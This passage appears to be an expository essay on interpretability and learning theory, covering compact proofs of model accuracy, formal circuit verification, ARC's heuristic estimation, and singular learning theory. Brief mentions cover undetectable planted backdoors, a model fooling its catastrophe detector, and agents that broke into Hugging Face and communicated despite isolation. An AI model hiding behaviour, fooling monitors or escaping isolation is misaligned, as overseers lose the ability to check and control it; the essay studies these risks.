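*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three stages. Gauderis and colleagues summarise them as breaking a model into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. Compositional interpretability mainly addresses the first stage. Several problems with validation follow from the results above.

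Interchange intervention accuracy can miss an omission. If an explanation of our network uses only $h_1$ for $R$ and $h_2$ for $S$, it gets a perfect score because the test never intervenes on $h_4$. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers justify leaving out a component by showing that it has no causal effect. In a language model, this means testing a very large number of components, including groups of components that have an effect only in combination.

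Alongside a high score, researchers should report the same method's score on a random model, since flexible maps reach 100% even there. They already make a similar comparison when they test probes against probes trained on random labels. They can also try the method on a network built by hand, where they know the right answer. A method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that succeeds may still fail on a language model. Similarly, autoencoders that recovered the directions in artificial data still disagreed with one another on Pythia.

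Finally, researchers can try only a sample of the possible interventions on a language model. As with tests of behaviour, an explanation that correctly predicts the result of every intervention tried could still be wrong about the others. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every possible intervention.

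## What can be proved about a trained model

The simplest way to prove something about a model is to try every input. A model that reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 has $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and a computer can run the model on all of them. A large language model has about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of only ten tokens, which is far too many to try.

If we know why a model answers correctly, we may be able to prove that it does so on a large class of inputs at once. Such a proof is called compact if it is much shorter than checking every input.

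Compact proofs also give us a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a version in which a program uses the weights and the explanation to calculate a level of performance that the model is certain to reach. A better explanation leads to a higher guaranteed level, or to the same level with less computation. Convoluted explanations do badly because the program has to check every special case in them. This should count against the flexible maps that can make any algorithm pass a test of causal abstraction.

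### One inequality for 17 million inputs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using models that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models are transformers with one attention head and no feed-forward step. They give larger numbers more attention and copy whatever they attend to into the answer. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.44.

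Consider an idealised model in which the factor is exactly 3.44, and the head adds 22 times each number's attention weight to that number's score. (In the trained models, the corresponding average was also about 22.) Let $m$ be the largest of the four numbers. The hardest case is when the other three are all $m-1$. The attention on $m$ is then

$$\frac{3.44}{3.44 + 3} \approx 0.534,$$

and $m-1$ gets the remaining 0.466, so the model answers $m$. In every other case $m$ has a larger lead. We have therefore proved that the model is right on all 16,777,216 inputs, using a single comparison. The same argument works for any factor above 3.

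Trained models are messier. For example, the last number also affects the scores directly, without passing through the attention head. Suppose such effects can move any score up or down by as much as 2.5, and we know nothing else about them. The score of $m$ then needs a lead of more than 5, but in the hardest case its lead is only about 1.5. We can still prove something in at least two ways:

- We can give up on every input that contains $m-1$. On the others, the lead is at least 13. They make up 93.9% of all inputs, so the model is at least 93.9% accurate.
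- We can count how often $m-1$ appears. The lead is at least 5.5 unless it appears three times, which happens on only 252 inputs. This takes a few more calculations, but it guarantees an accuracy of over 99.998%.

The model may also be right on the inputs we gave up on. We just haven't proved it.

### How much accuracy the shorter proofs lost

Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models, which differed only in their random seeds. Each had 8,320 weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. They then tried 102 proof strategies on every model. Each strategy calculates a number from the weights and includes a mathematical argument that, for any model of this design, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the calculation uses the worst possible value.

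They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Four of the strategies gave these results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Reduce the inputs to simpler cases | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat many of those cases together | 2 million | 70.2% |
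| The same, with a cruder way of bounding sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof uses the model's reliance on only one attention head to mix information. If such a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that combine them. The third proof also uses the explanation of the attention head. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so we can assume the worst about all of them at once.

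A small example shows how the last two proofs differ. Suppose we want the lowest possible value of $10y + (-10y + z)$, where $y$ is 0 or 1 and $z$ is −1 or 1. The sum equals $z$, so its lowest value is −1. But if we minimise the two parts separately, we get 0 and −11, which add up to −11. This is too low because the first part uses $y = 0$ and the second uses $y = 1$. Moving the $-10y$ into the first part before minimising gives the right answer. Gross and colleagues used the same trick where they knew that one part of a sum hardly depended on one of its variables, and it doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

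More faithful explanations also gave better guarantees. Several proof strategies replaced the model's table of attention scores with a simpler one in which each score depends only on the size of the number being attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was usually higher for models whose real table was closer to the simplified one.

These proofs are not competitive with sampling as a way to measure accuracy. A few thousand random inputs can show, with high confidence, that one of these models is more than 99% accurate. A guarantee of 95.3% is certain, but it still allows about 790,000 wrong answers. The reduction in computation also varies a lot between tasks. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than trying every input, while the proofs about networks trained on permutations were only three times faster. Gross and colleagues add that their proofs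 gave no qualitatively new insight into the models.

### Circuits that match the model on every nearby input

A proof can also establish whether a circuit behaves like the whole network. Researchers usually find a circuit by removing components one at a time and checking whether the output stays nearly the same on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced this check with a proof that covers whole regions of inputs.

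For example, suppose a model computes $x_1 + \max(0, x_2 - 0.5)$ and a proposed circuit keeps only $x_1$. The two agree at $x_2 = 0.4$. If $x_2$ varies by up to 0.2 from that value, $x_2 - 0.5$ lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so the removed term lies between 0 and 0.1. This proves that the circuit's error is at most 0.1 on all of the infinitely many inputs in this range. If we only allow an error of 0.05, the circuit fails at $x_2 = 0.6$, where its error is 0.1, even though it matches the model at $x_2 = 0.4$.

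Hadad and colleagues did this for image classifiers with an existing verification program. They connected the network $f_G$ and the circuit $f_C$ to the same input and had the program check that

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ with } \|z - x_j\| \le \varepsilon,$$

where the $x_j$ are given images, and $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are small. In this test, the components outside the circuit were set to zero. The circuits found by sampling often failed it:

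| Images | Sampled circuits that passed | Time per circuit, sampled | Time per circuit, proved | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 50 min | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 10 min | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 17 min | 28.9 | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 3 min | 5.8 | 6.8 |

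Sizes are counted in neurons for the digits and in convolutional filters, which are larger components, for the rest. All the proved circuits pass by construction and are only slightly larger, and their main drawback is the time they take to produce.

A second guarantee covers the values given to the removed components. Setting them to zero is somewhat arbitrary, since they may never all be zero in normal use. The researchers therefore proved, for other circuits, that the output stays nearly the same for any values the removed components could reach on a region of inputs. For the photographs, this took about 90 minutes per circuit.

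The third guarantee is that a circuit has no unnecessary parts. A search that removes one component at a time may leave some in. Suppose a network outputs the exclusive or of six components, which compute $b$, $a$, $a$, $a \oplus b$, $a \oplus b$ and 0. The first component is enough, because the others cancel. But if the search has reduced the circuit to the first three, $b \oplus a \oplus a$, it stops there, because removing any one of them changes the output, even though removing both copies of $a$ together would not.

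Hadad and colleagues proved that the search cannot get stuck in this way if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also showed that certain combinations of the first two guarantees have this property. Even then, the search may miss a smaller circuit made of different components.

Somebody still has to work out what algorithm a guaranteed circuit carries out before it can serve as an explanation. The guarantee also holds only near the chosen images. The networks are standard test cases for verification programs, and the researchers acknowledge that such programs are still limited on state-of-the-art models. The proofs of Gross and colleagues cover every input, but only for small transformers. The largest Llama 2 model has more than eight million times as many weights.

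### Why small errors grow

These methods are hard to scale partly because a proof has to allow for the worst combination of everything we don't know.

Suppose the error in approximating one step of a model is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 0.01 or −0.01, and we apply it to a vector of 1,000 numbers, each 1 or −1. If the signs in the matrix are random, most of the contributions cancel, and each resulting number typically has size about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$. But if we know only the size of the entries, we have to allow for results as large as $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$. After four such steps, the typical size is about 0.01, while the worst case is 10,000.

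Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer model. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and approximating the whole table causes only a small error. To save computation, they tried approximating each matrix separately, but then they had to allow for an error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors fail to add up. If so, searching longer for a compact proof would not help, and we would have to settle for something weaker than a proof.

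### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is trying to develop such a weaker standard. It looks for heuristic explanations, which give an estimate that later evidence can overturn. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* uses the digits of π as an example. We know of no reason for any digit to be more common than the others, so our best guess is that a tenth of the digits are zeros. We would change this guess if somebody pointed out a pattern.

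This approach could be most useful for rare events, where sampling hardly works. In an example from Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Testers would need around $10^{18}$ samples to see one, but they could estimate the three separate probabilities from a few million samples.

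The weak point is the assumption that the conditions are independent. If two of them always occur together, the true probability is $10^{-12}$, a million times higher. A proof would have to rule out every such connection, while a heuristic estimate leaves out connections that nobody has found.

ARC's working hypothesis, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that estimates of this kind can always do at least as well as sampling. Let $M_\theta(c, x)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $s$ be an explanation of the model that is no longer than the weights, up to a constant factor. The claim is that some estimator $G$ satisfies

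$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta, s, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big]$$

and takes about as long as running the model $1/\varepsilon^2$ times. The right-hand side is the error we would expect from averaging that many random runs. The input has two parts because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer. With a random $c$, there are too many answers to list.

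The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it never relies on the assumption that untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise conjecture.

In May 2026, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success with a method for feed-forward networks with random weights. The method calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. For instance, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, then $3x_1 + 4x_2$ is normal with standard deviation 5, and the average of $\max(0, 3x_1 + 4x_2)$ is $5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 2.0$. After the first layer the activations are no longer normal, so the method also tracks variances, correlations and higher-order statistics.

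In theory, this method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the width of the network. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate some probabilities a hundred times smaller than a comparable amount of sampling could detect, with an error below 30%. But it often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised the code for their hardware. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve on these methods, says they fail as networks get deeper.

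Trained networks are much harder, because training can create dependencies that the method doesn't track. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 collection from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains tiny trained networks, some of which find the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

A network with 10 weights shows what ARC means by understanding. It takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and should output the smaller. Its choice depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ take different values in different sectors of the plane. Near the line $x_0 = x_1$, the coefficients agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network's dividing line is therefore slightly tilted, and it gives wrong answers in two thin wedges, which together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. The full circle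 is $2\pi$ radians, so the error rate should be about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate, and checking it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

The next larger network that ARC studied closely, after the one with 32 weights, has 432. It finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. The researchers could explain five of its 16 neurons, some of which keep track of the largest number so far. They used this understanding to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But they could not turn the same understanding into an estimate of the original network's accuracy that competed with sampling, and they said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

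Gross and colleagues proved theorems about models with 8,320 weights, yet 432 are too many for ARC, partly because ARC sets a higher standard. Their guarantees would also miss that standard, since they were much less accurate than sampling. The tasks also differ, since the transformer that Gross and colleagues studied compares its numbers in a single step, while ARC's network reads them one at a time and feeds its activations back into itself.

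In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. The plan depends on two assumptions: that every behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network was. The director considers the first very likely and the second less than 50% likely.

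### Networks without short proofs

Some networks may have no compact proof at all. To see why, we can turn a logic puzzle into a network. Suppose the inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and so on are all 0 or 1, and the puzzle is a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". This condition fails only when $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$, so the neuron

$$\max(0,\; c - a - b)$$

is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. We make one such neuron for each condition. The output, $\max(0, 1 - \text{their sum})$, is then 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 if any of them fails.

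The explanation "this network always outputs 0" is correct exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Checking it on all inputs is therefore as hard as showing that a puzzle has no solution, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every puzzle. Most complexity theorists also believe that some unsolvable puzzles have no short proof that they are unsolvable. If they are right, and an output of 1 stands for something harmful, then some networks are harmless on every input but have no short proof that they are harmless.

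Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even for a single input. Suppose a network's output needs at least one active component from each of several overlapping groups, and the input activates every component. A faithful circuit must keep at least one component from each group. Keeping as few as possible is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so a method that is fast in every case would also give fast methods for many other problems believed to be hard.

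Less ambitious versions of the problem are easier. If we can quickly check whether a circuit is faithful, we can find a faithful circuit that would stop being faithful if any single component were removed, using at most about $n^2$ checks for $n$ components. Hadad and colleagues also describe a weaker requirement, due to Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, that the circuit contain at least one component whose removal would make it unfaithful. Finding such a circuit takes only about $\log n$ checks.

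Assuming the standard conjectures, these worst-case results imply that no fast method works for every network, but they do not show that trained networks are among the hard ones. Programs for the hitting set problem are often fast in practice, and Hadad and colleagues used one to look for the smallest circuits.

This can't be relied on if somebody deliberately made the model hard to analyse. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that a developer could plant behaviour in a model that nobody could efficiently detect. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a similar concern as a reason to follow the whole training process and record new structure as it appears, instead of analysing only the finished weights. Only people who can observe the training could do this.

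### Proving the right statement

Gross and colleagues point out that their method works for any measure of performance that has a formal specification. The right answer is easy to define when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal specification of "harmless".

We could require, for example, that a model's replies never name a chemical on a list of dangerous ones. This requirement is precise, and in principle we could prove that a model meets it. But a model could meet it and still describe how to make a poison in other words, and would break the requirement by telling a firefighter which substances to keep apart. So even a correct proof would not show that the model is safe.

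The same problem occurs inside mathematics. In a hypothetical example from Levine, a tool for proving inequalities returns a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than its user had in mind. A mathematician can notice this by reading the statement. A formal statement of a property like harmlessness could be extremely long, and people disagree about what it should contain.

Another approach is to use a second AI system to judge which outputs are harmful. *Competing with sampling* describes a "catastrophe detector" $C$, which returns 1 if an output $M(x)$ is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a catastrophe is then well defined as the average of $C(M(x))$. But a proof would show only that the detector rarely returns 1, and ARC notes that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it. We would also have to specify the distribution of inputs, and nobody has a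 formula for what people will ask a chatbot.

Interpretability does not currently solve the problem of specifying what we want a model to do. Barez and colleagues write that its methods help to verify and control behaviour, while other methods, such as training on human feedback, specify which behaviour we want. How to combine them is an open question. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's plan. One difficulty is defining the difference between making the world better and making the user think it is better.

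Narrower properties are easier to specify. We can define what it means for two versions of a model to give nearly the same probabilities, or for an agent never to call a particular function without permission. Proving such properties would be useful, but a model that has all of these properties can still do harm.

### What AI-written software proofs change

AI has recently made it easier to prove things about ordinary software. Levine notes that mathematics done with AI often comes with a formal proof that a machine can check. AI can write the same kind of proof about a program, for example to show that the program never makes a memory error, such as reading past the end of a list.

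People can accept these proofs without trusting the AI, because a simple program can check each step. The same would be true of an AI-written proof about a neural network, so AI could help by trying far more proof strategies than the 102 that Gross and colleagues tried.

However, the success with software does not carry over directly. Harmlessness has no exact definition, unlike a memory error. Programmers also write code in separate parts, each with a purpose, and a proof can often follow their reasons for expecting the code to work. Nobody chose a language model's weights for such reasons. We could prove that the software running a model multiplies its matrices correctly, but the proof would not cover the numbers in the matrices, which determine how the model behaves.

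Software proofs may be useful sooner for the systems around a model than for the model itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face from one another, but they communicated anyway. A proof that the isolating software lets no messages through would hold for agents with any weights. It would not prevent an agent from doing harm through the channels it is allowed to use, such as by giving dangerous advice in an ordinary reply.

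## Why training finds one solution and not another

A proof about a trained model takes the model's weights as given. Training could have produced other weights, because a large network has an enormous number of settings that fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs. Levine mentions two results that illustrate how little the training data constrain a network. Large networks can reach zero training error even when experimenters replace the labels with random ones, and a two-layer network with only $2n+d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions.

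Classical theory explains good performance on new examples by counting parameters, but this approach is not useful for networks this flexible. Trained networks still usually do well on new examples from the same source as their training data, so training must favour some solutions over others. The solution it favours may be the wrong one for inputs from a different source.

### An agent that learned to go right

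Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right rather than to reach the coin. The mistake appeared only when the coin was somewhere else. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills under a distribution shift but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

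A very simple agent can show how training might choose between the two goals. Suppose the agent receives the input $x = (c, 1)$ when the coin is on its right and $(-c, 1)$ when the coin is on its left, where $c > 0$ is the size of the coin signal. It goes right if $w \cdot x > 0$. Every training example is $(c, 1)$, and the correct move is always "right".

Gradient descent on the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-w\cdot x})$, adds a positive multiple of $(c, 1)$ to the weights at every step. The total grows without limit, so the initial weights eventually stop mattering. If we then put the coin on the left, the sign of the score is the sign of

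$$(c, 1)\cdot(-c, 1) = 1 - c^2.$$

This is positive for $c = 0.5$, so the agent walks away from the coin, and negative for $c = 2$, so the agent goes to it. Both agents performed perfectly in training and differed only in the scale an engineer chose for representing the coin.

For linear policies, it is a theorem that the encoding, not the initial weights, determines which solution training finds. Levine asks what happens in nonlinear networks.

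**MAIS-08, a predictive theory of out-of-distribution generalization.** A two-layer network learns to imitate optimal play in a one-dimensional version of the coin game, by gradient descent on the logistic loss. The coin is in a random position in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability, over the random initial weights, that the trained network goes right when the coin is elsewhere. The answer should depend on $\varepsilon$, the width of the network and the encoding of the input.

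Under certain conditions, infinitely wide networks behave like linear policies here. For finite networks, the problem is open for every $\varepsilon$, including zero, even with only two hidden neurons.

### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, is one theory of why training finds a particular solution. It starts from how much of the space of possible weights each solution occupies.

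Two models each have two weights, $a$ and $b$, between −1 and 1. The correct output is always zero, and the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance one. The first model outputs $ax_1 + bx_2$, so its average squared error is $a^2 + b^2$. The second multiplies its input $x$ by $a$ and then by $b$, so it outputs $abx$ and its average squared error is $a^2b^2$.

The first model is right only at the point $(0, 0)$. The second is right whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$, which gives two lines that cross. The share of all weight settings with an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is $\pi\varepsilon/4$ in the first model and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big(1 + \tfrac12\ln(1/\varepsilon)\big)$ in the second:

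| Allowed error $\varepsilon$ | $a^2 + b^2$ | $a^2b^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.79% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0079% | 5.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000079% | 0.79% |

In general, for a smooth enough loss, the volume of weights within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum behaves like

$$v(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1} \qquad \text{as } \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. The first model has $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$, and the second has $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $m = 2$. A smaller coefficient means nearly optimal weights are more plentiful.

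A model is regular if different weights always give different functions and the loss has positive curvature in every direction at its single optimum. A regular model with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$. Neural networks are singular, and their $\lambda$ can be much smaller than $d/2$. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the function. The same thing happens in the chain when $b = 0$.

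### The price of complexity

The theory applies to Bayesian learning, in which the learner keeps a probability distribution over all weight settings instead of picking one. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$. After seeing the examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$, it multiplies the prior by the probability that each $w$ gave to those examples and rescales the result, which is called the posterior. The free energy measures how badly the whole model, prior included, predicted the data:

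$$F_n = -\log \int \prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i \mid w)\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

Watanabe proved that if some setting of the weights matches the true distribution exactly, and some technical conditions hold, then

$$F_n = nS_n + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

Here $S_n$ is the average surprise of someone who knows the true distribution, and the last term stays bounded as $n$ grows. The middle terms are a penalty for complexity. Roughly, we cannot detect an error smaller than about $1/n$ from $n$ examples, so the weights that are still plausible fill a volume of about $v(1/n)$. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that volume.

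With 10,000 examples, $\log n$ is about 9.2, so the penalty is 9.2 for the regular model and $4.6 - \log 9.2 \approx 2.4$ for the chain. Leaving aside the bounded terms, the chain therefore gives the data a probability about 900 times higher, although both models have two weights and can represent the truth. The coefficient $\lambda$ also determines how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The learner's expected error, measured as a KL divergence, is about $\lambda/n$, or 0.0001 for the regular model and 0.00005 for the chain.

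The formula also holds near each solution, using that solution's *local* learning coefficient. Among solutions that fit perfectly, the posterior increasingly concentrates on those with the smallest coefficient. If the fits differ, the posterior trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one solution has an excess loss of 0.01 per example and a coefficient of 5, while another has no excess loss and a coefficient of 20. The posterior favors the solution with the smaller value, comparing $0.01n + 5\log n$ for the first with $20\log n$ for the second. It favors the simpler solution up to about 14,400 examples and the more accurate one after that.

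This kind of simplicity does not guarantee good behaviour. In the coin game, "move right" may well be simpler than "go to the coin". Levine points out that nothing in the theory makes the preferred solution the intended one.

### Measuring the coefficient in language models

Mathematicians can calculate the learning coefficient exactly only for special models. Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, found formulas for a widely used family of statistical models. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. A language model has millions or billions of variables, so researchers have to estimate its learning coefficient.

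The usual estimator, from Lau and colleagues, explores the surroundings of the trained weights $w^*$. It draws random settings $w$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w - w^*\|^2\right),$$

where $L_n$ is the training loss, $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and $\gamma$ keeps it near $w^*$. The estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*)\big).$$

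For a loss of $a^2 + b^2$, ignoring $\gamma$, the average of $a^2$ over the samples is $1/(2n\beta)$. Each of the two directions therefore adds ½ to the estimate, giving the correct answer of 1. A direction in which the loss grows like $a^4$ would add ¼, and a completely flat one would add nothing. Researchers draw the samples by running gradient descent with random noise added at every step.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked this estimate while training a language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into five stages at the points where the estimate levelled off, and looked for changes in the model during each one. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow the current one. By step 6,500 it had learned common sequences of three or four tokens. Between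 steps 6,500 and 17,000 it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to do linear regression from examples in its input. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, its estimated coefficient fell sharply. During this period the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, a decline that tests on typical inputs would not have shown.

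The researchers did not show that changes in the coefficient cause changes in the model. They also could not fully explain why the coefficient sometimes falls, since in the best-understood examples of staged learning, training moves from simple solutions to complex ones.

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues studied much larger models, from the Pythia family, with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. If many nearby settings of the weights work equally well, we should be able to round the weights coarsely without raising the loss much. They measured how many rounding levels each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of levels grew almost linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2$ of at least 0.98).

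This is encouraging, but both quantities generally rise during training, so a close fit within one training run is less impressive than it sounds. The absolute values are also implausible. The estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. According to the researchers' own formula, the number of bits needed per weight is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

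which for the largest model would be less than a millionth of a bit. They acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, and that the theoretically justified value of $\beta$ was too small to give stable results. For this reason they mainly compared estimates within a single model, using the same settings throughout training, and assumed that the settings do not distort such comparisons.

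More recent work uses the same sampler to study individual parts of a model. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) slightly change the mixture of training text, for instance by adding more legal documents or code, and calculate how a chosen component would respond. In a transformer with 3 million weights, the pattern of responses separated the attention heads that form the induction circuit from those that handle common phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* groups tokens by such responses and finds 510 interpretable clusters in the smallest Pythia model.

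*Patterning* (2026) reverses the procedure by choosing training data to produce a desired structure. Reweighting the data made the induction circuit of a small language model form earlier or later, as intended. This result comes from an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a correlation. It shows that the calculated responses can guide training, but not that the learning coefficient determines which solution training finds.

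### Why some patterns are learned first

We can calculate what gradient descent does in a deep linear network instead of measuring it. Such a network multiplies its input by several matrices, $W_L \cdots W_1 x$, with no nonlinear step in between. It can only represent linear functions, but its loss is still a complicated function of the weights.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one. The matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[yx^\top]$ then describes the relation between inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. The singular value decomposition splits $\Sigma$ into separate patterns, each linking one direction of the input to one direction of the output with a strength $s$, its singular value. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed that if the initial weights line up with these directions, the network learns each pattern independently of the others.

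In a network with two matrices, let $u$ and $v$ be the two weights for a pattern of strength $s$. Its contribution to the loss is $\tfrac12(s - uv)^2$, and gradient descent with very small steps follows

$$\tau\dot u = v(s - uv), \qquad \tau\dot v = u(s - uv),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $u$ and $v$ start out equal, the learned strength $a = uv$ obeys the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit:

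$$\tau\dot a = 2a(s - a), \qquad a(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st/\tau}}$$

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to $a$ itself. The network has learned half of the pattern at time $\frac{\tau}{2s}\log\left(\frac{s}{a_0} - 1\right)$, so it learns strong patterns earlier. With $\tau = 1$, two patterns of strength 3 and 1, and a starting value of one millionth for both, we get:

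| Time | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

The loss falls in steps. It hardly changes between times 3 and 5 because the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still decrease in some directions. If we stop training at time 5, the network has learned only the stronger pattern. In this model, we can say exactly which structure the network learns and when.

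The result depends on special initial weights, but similar behaviour occurs more widely. *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) shows that the patterns also stay separate when gradient descent takes steps of ordinary size. Levine describes a theorem of Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz about two-layer nonlinear networks whose target depends on only a few of the inputs. These networks learn in stages too, and the wait before each stage depends on how many inputs the network has to combine at once. Nobody has an equally exact account of the networks people use in practice.

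### Sudden success after a long wait

Some networks fit their training data early but get much better at unseen examples only long afterward, in an abrupt jump called grokking. The transformer that learned addition modulo 113 with a Fourier algorithm is a well-known case. Grokking differs from the staircase, which is a series of drops in the training loss, because a network's training loss is already low when it groks.

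Singular learning theory suggests why a network might replace a memorised table with a general algorithm. Both can fit the training pairs equally well, but the table probably uses more of the network's capacity and so has a larger learning coefficient. Moving to the algorithm would therefore lower the free energy with almost no change in the training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) takes this view, treating the two solutions as separate basins of the loss.

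The explanation is incomplete because the free energy depends on the number of examples, not on how long training has lasted. A Bayesian learner given all the training pairs would prefer the simpler solution immediately. The theory may explain which solution the network reaches, but the long delay before it does must come from how gradient descent moves through the weights.

### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

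The main objection to using this theory for neural networks is that Watanabe's theorem describes a learner that considers every setting of the weights, while gradient descent follows a single path. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) notes that genuine Bayesian inference is not computationally feasible. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to staged learning under gradient descent as a conjecture.

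In the chain with loss $a^2b^2$, the square around the crossing point where $a$ and $b$ are both between −0.1 and 0.1 makes up 1% of all weight settings. It contains 18% of the settings with a loss below $10^{-4}$ and 55% of those with a loss below $10^{-8}$. The Bayesian posterior therefore concentrates around the crossing point as the data accumulate.

Gradient descent with very small steps instead keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so from (0.9, 0.5) it goes to about (0.75, 0) and stays there. Simon and colleagues describe a general rule that each continuous symmetry of a network gives a quantity that training conserves. Here the symmetry is that doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the function unchanged.

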